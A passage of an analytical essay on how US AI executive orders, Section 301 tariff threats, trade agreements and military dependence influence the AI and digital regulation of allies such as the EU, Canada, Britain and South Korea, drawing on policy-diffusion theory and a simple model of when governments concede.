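# How changes in US policy reach the AI regulation of allied countries

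## US policy changes and allied AI rules since 2023

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are based in the United States, whose government has changed course on AI several times since 2023. Many US allies have written or rewritten their AI rules over the same period. An ally here means a country that the United States has committed to defend, mainly the members of NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The European Union also counts, since 23 of its 27 members belong to NATO, and it has the most extensive AI law of the group.

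American officials can influence allied countries' AI rules by threatening tariffs, hinting that military help depends on cooperation elsewhere, or restricting the supply of chips. They can also influence these rules without acting, if foreign governments worry about losing investment to a less regulated rival. To tell these routes apart, one needs to know what Washington did, what the allies' laws contain, and how political scientists trace a policy from one country to another. An AI safety rule requires developers or users to take steps to prevent serious harm, such as assessing risks, testing a system before release, or reporting an accident. Many of Washington's disputes with its allies over technology concern taxes and social media rather than AI safety.

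### Executive orders in Washington

Congress has passed no general law on AI. Presidents have instead issued executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies. These orders mostly define national policy, as Lattof (2026) explained to Colorado's legislators in *Artificial Intelligence*. A president can cancel a predecessor's orders with a signature, which is one reason American AI policy can reverse within a week.

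The first major US policy change in this period was the executive order on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions that the order assigned to over 50 federal bodies, using methods that included regulating industry and working with foreign partners. The order's best-known provision required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government.

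Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day of his inauguration, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he issued a replacement, which commits the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to its text in the Federal Register (2025). The revocation did not by itself undo what agencies had done under Biden, so Trump told advisers to review all of it and told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new goal. He also gave the advisers 180 days to produce an action plan.

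The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. According to the consultancy Software Improvement Group, the plan sets out more than 90 federal actions under three headings: faster innovation, American AI infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. The third heading concerns allies most directly because it made AI policy abroad an explicit part of the program.

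In December 2025 Trump issued an order against state AI laws, which several states had passed while Congress had passed none. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text of the order, criticizes a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes and singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Under the order, the Justice Department sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department lists the laws it considers onerous. States on that list lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies must consider whether they can limit their own grants to states that pass no conflicting AI law or promise not to enforce the one they have. In March 2026 the White House issued recommendations for Congress, and the National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists the override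 of certain state AI laws among their seven subjects.

None of this bound a foreign government, but allied governments could learn a good deal from it about how the administration regarded AI regulation in general and which tools it was willing to use at home.

On June 2, 2026, Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable ("frontier") models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated this as a sharp change of policy, but it was a limited one. Companies may decline, and officials gained no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework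 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, the administration announced another order and an accord with industry, and Vice President JD Vance argued for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

The website Legis1, discussing a Congressional Research Service paper on the June order, describes the overall change as a move from AI safety to AI security, focused on cyberattacks and national defence. An ally trying to copy US policy at the end of 2026 would therefore find that the US government wants early access to new models but will not require anyone to provide it.

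### The EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The law sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are and sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many tasks and are built into many products. The table follows the European Commission's current guide to the Act, including the later dates that the EU agreed in 2026.

| Part of the Act | Examples | Applies from | Main enforcer |
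|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Social scoring; scraping the internet for face images to build recognition databases | February 2025; a ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, from December 2026 | National authorities |
| High-risk systems | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring, safety parts of products | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | National authorities |
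| Transparency duties | Telling people that they are talking to a machine; labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | National authorities |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office |

Most AI falls outside all four rows. A spam filter or a video game carries no new duties.

The high-risk rules resemble ordinary product safety law. The maker of a system that ranks job applicants, for example, will have to assess the risks, check the quality of the training data, keep logs and documentation, and arrange for human oversight before selling it. The rules for general-purpose models are lighter for most developers and cover matters such as transparency and copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", for instance to public security, its developer must also evaluate it and assess and reduce the risks. A model is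 put in this group if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the Commission designates it. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply.

These extra duties matter most to the question of American influence because they are the part of European law closest to what AI safety researchers ask for, and because they fall heavily on American firms. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) gives three general-purpose models as examples, of which two come from OpenAI and Google and the third is French.

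Each member state has to split enforcement between at least one notifying authority, which appoints the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale, and a market surveillance authority, which can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines after sale. The deadline for naming these authorities was August 2, 2025. Seven months later, by Marcelin's count, the European Commission's list of national contact points included eight of the 27 member states. The Commission can open legal proceedings against governments that are late.

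Only the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. Its AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and fine the developer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group.

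The European Commission negotiates trade agreements with the US for the whole EU, and it also decides how strictly to enforce the AI Act's rules on models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Repealing a duty in the Act requires public votes by the European Parliament and the member states' governments, but the Commission could relax enforcement without those votes, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

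### The other European laws in dispute

Much American pressure on Europe's "tech rules" concerns a few measures other than the AI Act and has little to do with AI safety. News reports tend to group these measures with the Act.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 sets out how online platforms must handle illegal content. Companies whose services have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks those services create for society. American critics mostly attack the act as censorship. The Digital Markets Act, also from 2022, is a competition law. It bars a few very large "gatekeepers", most of them American, from practices such as ranking their own products above a rival's. Individual countries, rather than the EU, levy digital services taxes on the revenue of large digital companies. France introduced one in 2019 and Britain in 2020.

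If a government drops its digital tax to avoid a US tariff, US pressure has changed its tax policy and left its AI safety rules unchanged. Such a case shows that pressure can work, but determining whether it works on AI safety rules requires separate evidence.

EU platform regulation does affect AI oversight in one case. When an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, the 2026 amendments make the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point for examining it. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards, but a concession to Washington that weakened those audits could also weaken a check on AI, even if the AI Act itself stayed the same.

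### Four ways a policy spreads

Political scientists call the process by which one country's policy choices affect another's "diffusion". The usual starting point is *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), which opened a symposium on the international diffusion of liberalism. To explain why privatization, open capital markets and democracy had spread so widely in the late twentieth century, it proposed four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Later work, including Fabrizio Gilardi's review of the field, *Transnational diffusion*, uses the same four.

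*Coercion* means that a powerful government deliberately changes a weaker government's incentives to get it to adopt a policy it would otherwise have refused. Trump's December 2025 order is an AI example, although it targeted American states, which could lose broadband money if they kept their AI laws. An international equivalent would be threatening an ally with tariffs unless it repealed a testing requirement. Simmons and colleagues also describe softer forms, which might not count as coercion. A large country sometimes changes the situation so much by acting alone that others have little choice but to follow. Their example is Mexico, which liberalized after the United States and Canada had made a free trade agreement without it.

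In *competition*, one government loosens its rules and others follow without being asked, because they fear losing investment or exports. This can happen even if investors only believe the looser rules are better for them. For example, a British government might shelve a bill on frontier models because it expects the labs to expand in California instead. Duane Swank's study in the symposium offers a suggestive precedent. After the American corporate tax reform of 1986, other rich countries followed the United States, and those that followed most closely had similar, lightly coordinated market economies. If AI rules behave like corporate taxes, which is very uncertain, Britain, Canada and Australia would probably loosen theirs sooner than Germany.

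*Learning* is a change of belief in response to evidence from abroad. For example, South Korea would be learning if it set up its own review of frontier models after seeing the American review catch a dangerous flaw before a release. If governments learn, policies that visibly work should spread faster than policies that do not. AI policy has so far produced little evidence to learn from. The EU's high-risk rules, for instance, do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can have studied their results. Governments are also selective about evidence. In a study of public-sector job cuts from the same symposium, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found that governments acted on signs that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted signs that a larger public sector helped it.

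*Emulation* is copying a policy without evidence of its results, because respected countries or influential experts have made it seem right. The national AI safety institutes may be an example. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan opened one in February 2024, before the British or American institute had much of a record to judge.

Simmons and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. The International Monetary Fund coerces a government when it attaches conditions to a loan, but the government may also adopt the Fund's advice because its own economists find it persuasive. Similarly, when American officials argue against regulation during a trade dispute, their allied counterparts may not know whether the argument or the dispute influenced them.

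### What would show that Washington caused a change

Simmons and colleagues take independent choice as their null hypothesis, the explanation to rule out before asking which mechanism carried a policy from one country to another. Two governments can adopt the same policy within weeks of each other, even if neither influenced the other, because both were responding to the same event.

The summer of 2026 offers an example. Trump's order on reviewing frontier models came in June. In July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which included a call to expand Europe's capacity to evaluate models before they reach the EU market. It would be easy to conclude that Brussels had followed Washington. But both governments were looking at the same new models, with the same worrying ability to break into computer systems, and each had reason enough to act if the other had done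 nothing. (They may have influenced each other as well. A shared shock does not exclude that; it just means that the timing alone cannot settle the matter.)

Timing is necessary but rather weak evidence that a US policy change influenced an ally's decision. It has to come after the change, and the evidence is stronger if the decision comes soon after and breaks with the ally's earlier plans. If ministers had already abandoned a bill in 2024, an order from January 2025 can't have been the cause. But Trump's reversal came so early in the period that nearly every allied decision came after it, whether or not the reversal influenced that decision.

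American influence is much more plausible if US officials asked for a particular change and the ally then made it. The demand has to match the concession, so a complaint about digital taxes does not explain a delay to rules on CV-sorting software. This test can detect coercion but not competition or emulation, which involve no demand. It would miss an ally that loosened its rules because US policy made it fear for its start-ups.

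Minutes, leaked drafts, testimony to parliament and later accounts by officials who were in the room are the best evidence of how a decision was made, and the hardest to get. Even this evidence deserves some suspicion, because ministers who gave way to Washington have good reason to deny it, and others have reason to exaggerate the pressure so that they can blame the US for something they wanted to do anyway. Simmons and colleagues cite James Vreeland's argument that governments often accept IMF loans because they want somebody outside to impose the conditions. A European government that already found the AI Act burdensome could use an American threat in the same way.

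Finally, attributing a change to US policy requires showing that other explanations don't fully account for it. In the preamble to the law that postponed the high-risk rules, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations in the member states. Marcelin counted eight contact points out of 27, which suggests that the preparations were indeed late. The preamble doesn't mention American pressure, but that proves little, because legislators would be unlikely to acknowledge such pressure there. Still, anyone who attributes the delay to Washington has to identify what the missing standards don't explain.

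Comparing allies can help show whether coercion explains changes in their AI rules. Simmons and colleagues reason that if coercion is at work, the countries that depend most on the powerful state should be the ones that give way. An ally that keeps its AI safety rules despite relying heavily on American troops and chips is therefore evidence against coercion, while a less dependent ally that drops its rules suggests competition or domestic politics. The studies in their symposium covered enough countries and years to make this kind of comparison statistically. For AI rules, there are only a few dozen allies, most of them bound by a single EU law, and about three years of events, so the argument has to proceed case by case.

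## Tariff threats and trade agreements

Tariffs are the most direct way for American officials to penalize an ally for its laws. The importing company pays the tariff at the border, but foreign exporters bear part of the cost because they must cut prices or lose customers. They complain to their own government, which may decide that a law on another subject isn't worth the trouble. Political scientists call it issue linkage when a government makes a concession on one subject, such as trade, depend on a concession on another, such as regulation. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (Feng, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes an example from June 2026, when Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne over France's 3% digital services tax. The threat gave French wine growers, who are also voters, a reason to oppose their government's tax on companies such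 as Google.

### The laws behind a tariff threat

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, but Congress has passed several laws that let the president impose tariffs under certain conditions. Those conditions determine how quickly the president can carry out a tariff threat and what the other government can do to avoid the tariff.

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president tax imports of a product, such as steel, at any rate and for as long as he likes if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. In August 2025 the US tariffs on steel, aluminum and copper under this law were all 50%, according to *Details Emerge on the U.S.-EU Trade Deal Announced in July* (2025), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine. A foreign government cannot cancel such a tariff by repealing a law, because the legal finding concerns the product.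 But the president can offer to lower the tariff in exchange for something else, and Trump's officials have made such offers.

Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements, can investigate a foreign government's laws and practices. After opening an investigation and consulting the government concerned, it decides whether a law or practice is "unjustifiable," "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" and burdens American commerce. If so, it proposes a remedy, usually a tariff, and hears objections. USTR announced its first case against a digital tax, France's, in July 2019, before the French Senate had voted on the tax. USTR's *Section 301*, the agency's log of these cases, lists the opening of the French investigation on July 16, the report on December 2, and the hearing on proposed tariffs in January 2020.

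Until February 2026, Trump had a much faster way to impose tariffs, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The act lets a president regulate imports during a national emergency, and Trump interpreted this as permission to set tariffs. It required no hearing or waiting period, so he could announce a tariff on a Friday and start collecting it the following week, which suited his preference for negotiating by deadline.

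On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in Learning Resources v. Trump that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. The Court reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports differs from the power to tax, which the Constitution reserves for Congress, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) reports that the decision ended both the "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025, which had covered almost every trading partner, and the separate tariffs that Trump had linked to fentanyl. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, told its members that tariffs under Sections 232 and 301 remained in place.

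Trump soon announced new tariffs under other laws (King & Spalding, *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates the President’s IEEPA Tariffs*, 2026). The first was a 10% tariff on imports from all countries, under a provision that limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them. As it ran out in July, the White House replaced it with Section 301 tariffs on more than 60 countries that it accused of failing to enforce bans on goods made with forced labor (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The rates ranged from 10% to 12.5%, according to Feng.

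A second round followed in November. USTR (2026) found that unreasonable policies in 14 economies had led to excess manufacturing capacity. The 14 include the EU, Japan and South Korea, according to Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026). USTR also investigated Norway, a NATO member, but left it out of the proposed tariffs for now. Feng's *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (2026) reports a proposed rate of 15% for the EU and up to 15% for Japan and South Korea. The hearing is due on January 25, 2027, so the tariffs will probably not take effect before February or March.

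The ruling slowed tariff threats but pushed the administration toward the law best suited to complaints about foreign regulation. Unlike the emergency tariffs, a Section 301 tariff requires a complaint about another country's laws or practices, and a European fine on an American company is an obvious candidate. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant whom Feng interviewed in July, thought Section 301 was turning from a tool for trade disputes into a general economic weapon. The forced labor case supports that view. If USTR can find an unreasonable practice in more than 60 countries at once, a government that repeals one disputed law has little assurance that USTR won't object to something else.

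### The complaint against foreign tech rules

A month after taking office, Trump set out his policy on foreign tech rules in a presidential memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). The policy is to respond with tariffs to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that the administration considers discriminatory or disproportionate. Trump told the US Trade Representative to decide whether to reopen the old Section 301 cases against the digital taxes of France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain, and whether to challenge Canada's. He also ordered an inquiry into whether European and British rules push American companies to moderate content in ways that undermine free speech, and a process for businesses to report foreign rules that hurt them. The accompanying fact sheet singled out the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, according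 to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025).

The memorandum does not mention AI, but its wording is broad enough to cover AI laws. Officials must consider foreign regulations that "could inhibit the growth or intended operation of United States companies", and any practice that could make a company jeopardize its intellectual property. An American lab that had to give the EU's AI Office technical documents about an unreleased model could complain on either ground.

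The US mainly argues that EU laws discriminate against American companies. In December 2025, USTR accused the EU and some member states of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service companies. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favors light regulation of technology, quotes the passage and argues for acting on it. American officials point out that the laws apply above size thresholds and that most of the companies above them are American. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in July 2026 that the EU's fines on Google alone came to more than 2% of the EU budget, and that this was more than many member states contribute.

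The European Commission responds that its rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", according to a spokesperson quoted in TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*. The thresholds are based on size, not nationality, and have covered TikTok's Chinese owner as well as Google and Apple. On this view, American firms pay most of the fines because they hold most of the market.

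Both descriptions are accurate, and the dispute is about whether a neutral rule with lopsided effects counts as discrimination. Evidence of intent would help settle it. The American side has some for the French digital tax, since French politicians called it the "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and USTR cited officials' statements when it opened the case. Such evidence is much harder to find for the rules on general-purpose AI models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold applies mostly to American labs, but it also applies to any French or Chinese lab that trains a large enough model. It also has a plausible safety rationale, because models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and so more dangerous in the wrong hands.

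That difference may not matter much in practice. American trade officials have reacted most strongly to fines, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Those officials would see a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act as similar to earlier fines on Google.

### When giving way pays

A simple model helps explain why some governments concede and others do not. Suppose Washington threatens a tariff unless an ally repeals a law. Let *L* be the ally's loss if the tariff comes, and *C* the harm to the ally from repealing the law, including lost revenue, lost protection for the public and political embarrassment. Let *p_r* be the chance of the tariff if the government refuses, and *p_c* the chance if it concedes.

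A government that refuses expects to lose *p_r* × *L*. A government that concedes pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p_c* × *L*. Conceding is therefore the cheaper choice when

(*p_r* − *p_c*) × *L* > *C*.

In an invented example, a tariff would cost €20 billion, and its chance is 0.5 if a government refuses to concede and 0.1 if it concedes. Conceding is then worth 0.4 × €20 billion, or €8 billion, so the government would give up a law that it valued at €5 billion. If the president is unpredictable and the chance of a tariff after conceding is still 0.4, conceding is worth only €2 billion. The government should then keep its law, even though refusing carries the same chance of the same tariff as before. The gap between the two chances matters more than the size of either, so a president weakens his own threats if he imposes tariffs on allies regardless of what they do.

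Canada is the clearest case of an ally giving way. It had passed a 3% digital services tax, with the first payments due on June 30, 2025, and earlier that month its finance minister was still saying that the tax would go ahead. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on June 27. On the evening of June 29, the Canadian government announced that it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed. Canada conceded what Trump had demanded two days after he broke off the talks, so it is hard to doubt that American pressure was the cause.

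The sums were lopsided too. Canada's parliamentary budget office had expected the tax to raise about C$7.2 billion over five years, or a little over C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sells the United States roughly C$600 billion of goods a year. If dropping the tax lowered the average tariff on those goods by just a quarter of a percentage point, it would save about C$1.5 billion a year in duty. (This is only a rough guide to Canada's loss, since American importers pay some of the duty and a tariff also destroys sales.)

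Britain faced the same demand and kept its tax. The 2% levy raises around £800 million a year, and Britain sells the United States about £60 billion of goods, so by the same calculation it would need a tariff cut of about 1.3 points, five times what Canada needed. Britain also had less reason to think the tax would prevent a deal, because it reached a trade agreement with Trump in May 2025 without dropping the tax. France has also kept its tax. Skadden notes that the earlier Section 301 cases against these European taxes ended in a settlement without tariffs, and this must have encouraged governments to wait.

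Canada benefited from its concession for about a month. On August 1, 2025, Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%, and in October he broke off talks again, this time over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario. The Canadian government may have overestimated how much protection the concession would bring, or it may have thought the talks were worth giving up the tax anyway.

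None of this involved AI safety rules. Canada had no such law to give up in negotiations, because its bill on high-risk AI had lapsed when Parliament was suspended in early January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office.

Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), a study of economic coercion, suggests another factor for the model. Drezner argued that a threatened government considers the disputes it expects to have later as well as the immediate consequences. If it expects many, it has more reason not to concede, because it would enter the next dispute weaker and with a reputation for giving in. Rivals therefore tend to resist even when resisting harms them, while allies, who expect few serious disputes, concede more readily. The paradox is that governments are keenest to threaten their rivals, on whom threats work badly. In one of Drezner's cases, the Korean peninsula, American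 pressure persuaded South Korea in the 1970s to give up a plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons, while North Korea proved far harder to persuade two decades later.

Drezner's argument adds the cost of inviting further demands, *F*, to the right-hand side of the model. A government then concedes only when (*p_r* − *p_c*) × *L* > *C* + *F*. In the invented case above, conceding was worth €8 billion and the law was worth €5 billion. If the government thinks conceding will lead to further demands costing €4 billion, it should refuse, because the total cost would be €9 billion.

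Canada's decision fits Drezner's account of allies reasonably well, since Canada is a close partner used to settling disputes with Washington and gave way within three days. But the account depends on allies expecting few disputes, and they have faced them steadily since 2025. If Drezner is right, allies should now be behaving more like rivals, and a threat that worked in June 2025 should work less well in 2026. The EU's conduct suggests this is happening, but the comparison with Canada proves little by itself because the EU has a much larger economy and can retaliate more forcefully.

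### What the agreements contain

The EU's agreement with the United States is a good place to look for pressure on AI rules because it covers European regulation in unusual detail. The two sides published it on August 21, 2025, as the *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (European Commission, 2025). It is a political statement, not a treaty, and uses phrases such as "intends to" and "commit to work together". The United States promises to cap its tariff on most European goods at 15%, and the EU promises to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods.

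One of the 19 terms covers digital trade. In it, the two sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirms that it "will not adopt or maintain network usage fees", which are charges that telecom companies would like to collect from services such as Netflix for carrying their traffic. Neither side will put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The text does not define "unjustified", so each side can keep its own view of whether the Digital Markets Act or the AI Act is such a barrier.

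The statement is much more specific on other subjects. The EU undertakes to address American concerns about its deforestation law, allow more flexibility in its carbon border levy, and reduce the burden of two corporate sustainability laws. For one of those two laws, the statement lists the parts to change, including the rules on when victims can sue. It does not mention the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act. If both sides had agreed to weaken the AI Act, the negotiators could have named it, as they did the deforestation law.

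Even the specific promises are weaker evidence of American influence than they look. In February 2025, six months before the statement, the Commission had already proposed changing the rules on when victims can sue, as part of its own drive to cut red tape. Many European governments opposed network fees. A government can easily promise a trading partner something it was going to do anyway, and the partner may not mind, since it can announce the promise as a victory.

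One less conspicuous term could affect AI regulation. The two sides agreed to increase technical cooperation between European and American standards bodies and to make it easier to check products in more industries. The AI Act relies on technical standards to specify what its rules for high-risk systems require, so American influence on those standards could affect how strict the rules are in practice. However, the term doesn't mention AI, and cooperation wouldn't necessarily weaken the standards. The statement's only direct mention of AI is the EU's stated intention to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

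South Korea's agreement is more specific. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States and South Korea commit to ensuring that American companies do not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers under Korean digital laws, including those on network usage fees and online platforms. They also commit to easing cross-border transfers of data, including location data, which Google had long wanted for its maps.

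Korea is a useful test because it did have an AI law at the time. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, puts safety duties on the developers of very large models and on AI used in sensitive areas such as health care. The fact sheet came out about ten weeks before the law was due to take effect, when one would expect an objection, but it does not mention the law. This suggests that the law mattered less to American negotiators than Google's maps did. The law took effect on schedule in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before any fines.

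The fact sheet did not end the dispute over platforms. In December 2025, a month after the two governments published their agreement, USTR and other officials repeatedly warned Korea that they might open a Section 301 case if its leaders continued with bills that would hurt American tech companies, according to the advocacy site Daily Torch (2026).

Of these agreements, only Britain's deals directly with AI safety, and it promotes it. Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a statement of intent with no legal force, during Trump's state visit in September 2025. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, and includes a partnership between Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart to improve the testing and understanding of advanced models. The deal contains no commitment to change any British AI rule.

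American officials suspended the deal with Britain in December 2025. Press reports attributed this to frustration over the wider trade talks, including Britain's digital tax and food standards. The suspension put a joint effort on AI safety at risk, so a trade dispute unrelated to AI could set back AI safety in an allied country even if nobody in Washington objected to a safety rule. How much harm the suspension did is less clear, since the two countries' AI institutes had worked together before the deal and did not need it to talk to each other.

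### What the EU did after signing

Four days after the joint statement with the EU, Trump threatened further tariffs, along with limits on chip exports, against countries that kept digital taxes or digital regulations. The threats have continued since, usually in response to a fine:

| Date | What the EU or its members did | American response |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The Commission fined Google $3.5 billion in an antitrust case | Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation |
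| December 2025 | Fines on X and Google | USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies |
| June 2026 | Some members planned new digital taxes | Trump threatened a 100% tariff on their goods |
| July 2026 | The Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act | Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted a "substantial" tariff |

*Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines* (Fortnam, 2025) reported the first of these threats, and Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported the one over new digital taxes. The December threat came closest to AI. USTR named European companies that do well in the American market and could face retaliation, including the French AI lab Mistral, as Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* noted. But Mistral was listed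 as a possible target, alongside DHL and the software company SAP, in a complaint that was still about taxes and fines.

Events in July 2026 showed that the agreement had settled little. On July 21, Foo (2026) reported in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* that 25 members of Congress had asked Trump for trade investigations of the EU's digital policies. The next day, BusinessEurope and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Statement* (2026) welcomed the trade agreement's implementation and the "greater predictability" it gave business. On July 23 the Commission fined Google for favoring its own services in search results and for stopping app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. Greer said the fine created uncertainty for the deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). On July 24 Trump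 announced his investigation and said the penalties "will be entirely reversed".

The Commission was evidently willing to fine Google despite two earlier threats over this kind of decision. *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, described the Commission's response to the June threats in similar terms. Repetition may have made the Commission more willing to act, because officials in Brussels are likely to lower their estimate of *p_r* when a president threatens the same investigation in September and December and has to announce it again in July.

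The threats may still have had an effect. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, and €890 million is well under 1% of the revenue of Google's parent company. The Commission may have chosen a modest figure because the offense deserved no more or because it wanted to avoid a trade war, and we can't tell which from the amount alone. ITIF also cites press reports that the two sides were setting up a "dialogue" on how the EU enforces its tech rules against American companies. Any EU concessions would likely come through that dialogue.

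In October 2026 the EU was considering a broad tax on all large companies to avoid singling out American tech firms, according to Yicai. This design would accommodate Washington's objection while still raising money from some of those firms.

American officials have also tied the metal tariffs to EU digital rules. The joint statement had said only that the two sides would "consider the possibility" of cooperating on steel and aluminum. In November 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told European ministers in Brussels that a better deal on the metals depended on changes to their digital rules. In October 2026 the administration repeated that it would not lower tariffs on steel and some other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a POLITICO report quoted by the digital rights advocate Penfrat (2026). The Commission told national governments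 about the demand and declined to comment publicly. By December, steel tariffs stood at 50% and the trade deal was under pressure, according to Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026).

These are unusually explicit examples of issue linkage because, unlike in many supposed cases of American influence, officials named the concession they wanted. The concession concerned a competition law, and softer enforcement of that law would not change any duty in the AI Act.

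The deal changed little for EU steel exporters, but it seems to have held for most other goods. Although the Supreme Court removed the legal basis for the US side of the deal, the rate that USTR proposed for the EU in November 2026 is the same 15% agreed in 2025. Countries without a finished deal face worse terms. By Feng's account, Indian goods would face a tariff of at most 17% with an agreement and 25% without one, and Vietnam risks another 15 points on top of 20%. On $10 billion of exports, India's eight-point difference comes to $800 million a year in duty. So *p_c* is not as high as Canada's experience suggests, and a government can still gain some protection by making a deal, though it can't be sure how long the protection will last or what Washington will ask for next.

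Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, called the November findings absurd and accused Trump of evading the Supreme Court to extract more concessions from trading partners. The prospect of a change in Congress gives allies another reason to wait. Ron Wyden, the Democrat who is to take over the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has promised to use every available tool against the tariffs.

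The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. An offer to cut steel tariffs if the EU treats Google more leniently arguably fits that definition. Besides imposing tariffs, the EU could respond by restricting the country's service companies, excluding its firms from public contracts, limiting its investments or suspending protection for some of its intellectual property. The United States sells the EU far more services than it buys from it, so these measures, unlike a tariff on bourbon, could hurt American tech companies.

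The procedure is slow, however, compared with Trump's tariff deadlines in 2025, which were often a matter of weeks. The Commission first investigates, normally for up to four months. National governments then vote on whether coercion has taken place, and a finding of coercion needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU must then try to negotiate an end to the coercion, and it can impose countermeasures only if that fails.

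The EU did not use the instrument during the 2025 tariff talks or in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for its use. Trump withdrew the threat within days. Countries that sell a lot to the United States, such as Germany, Italy and Ireland, have been wary of escalation, and several governments had security reasons for avoiding a break with Washington. In the model, the instrument could help the EU without being used, because the prospect of retaliation makes an American tariff less likely and so lowers *p_r*. But that works only if American officials believe that 15 governments would vote for it, and a government whose exporters rely on the American market has a reason to vote no even when it agrees that the coercion is real.

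## Military and intelligence dependence

Most US allies depend on the American military for things they could not replace within a few years, such as nuclear deterrence, satellite intelligence and missile defence. This dependence can change a regulatory decision even if nobody in Washington makes a threat. For example, European officials considering a fine on an American company may drop it if their governments are also asking for American missiles for Ukraine, because they fear the dispute will spread to military support. The political scientist Carl Friedrich used the term "rule of anticipated reactions" for cases like this, where people adjust to what a powerful actor might do without being ordered to.

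The model of tariff threats can include this fear. Let *S* be the ally's loss if the United States withdraws some of its military help, and let *q_r* and *q_c* be the chances of that if the ally refuses or concedes. The ally then concedes when

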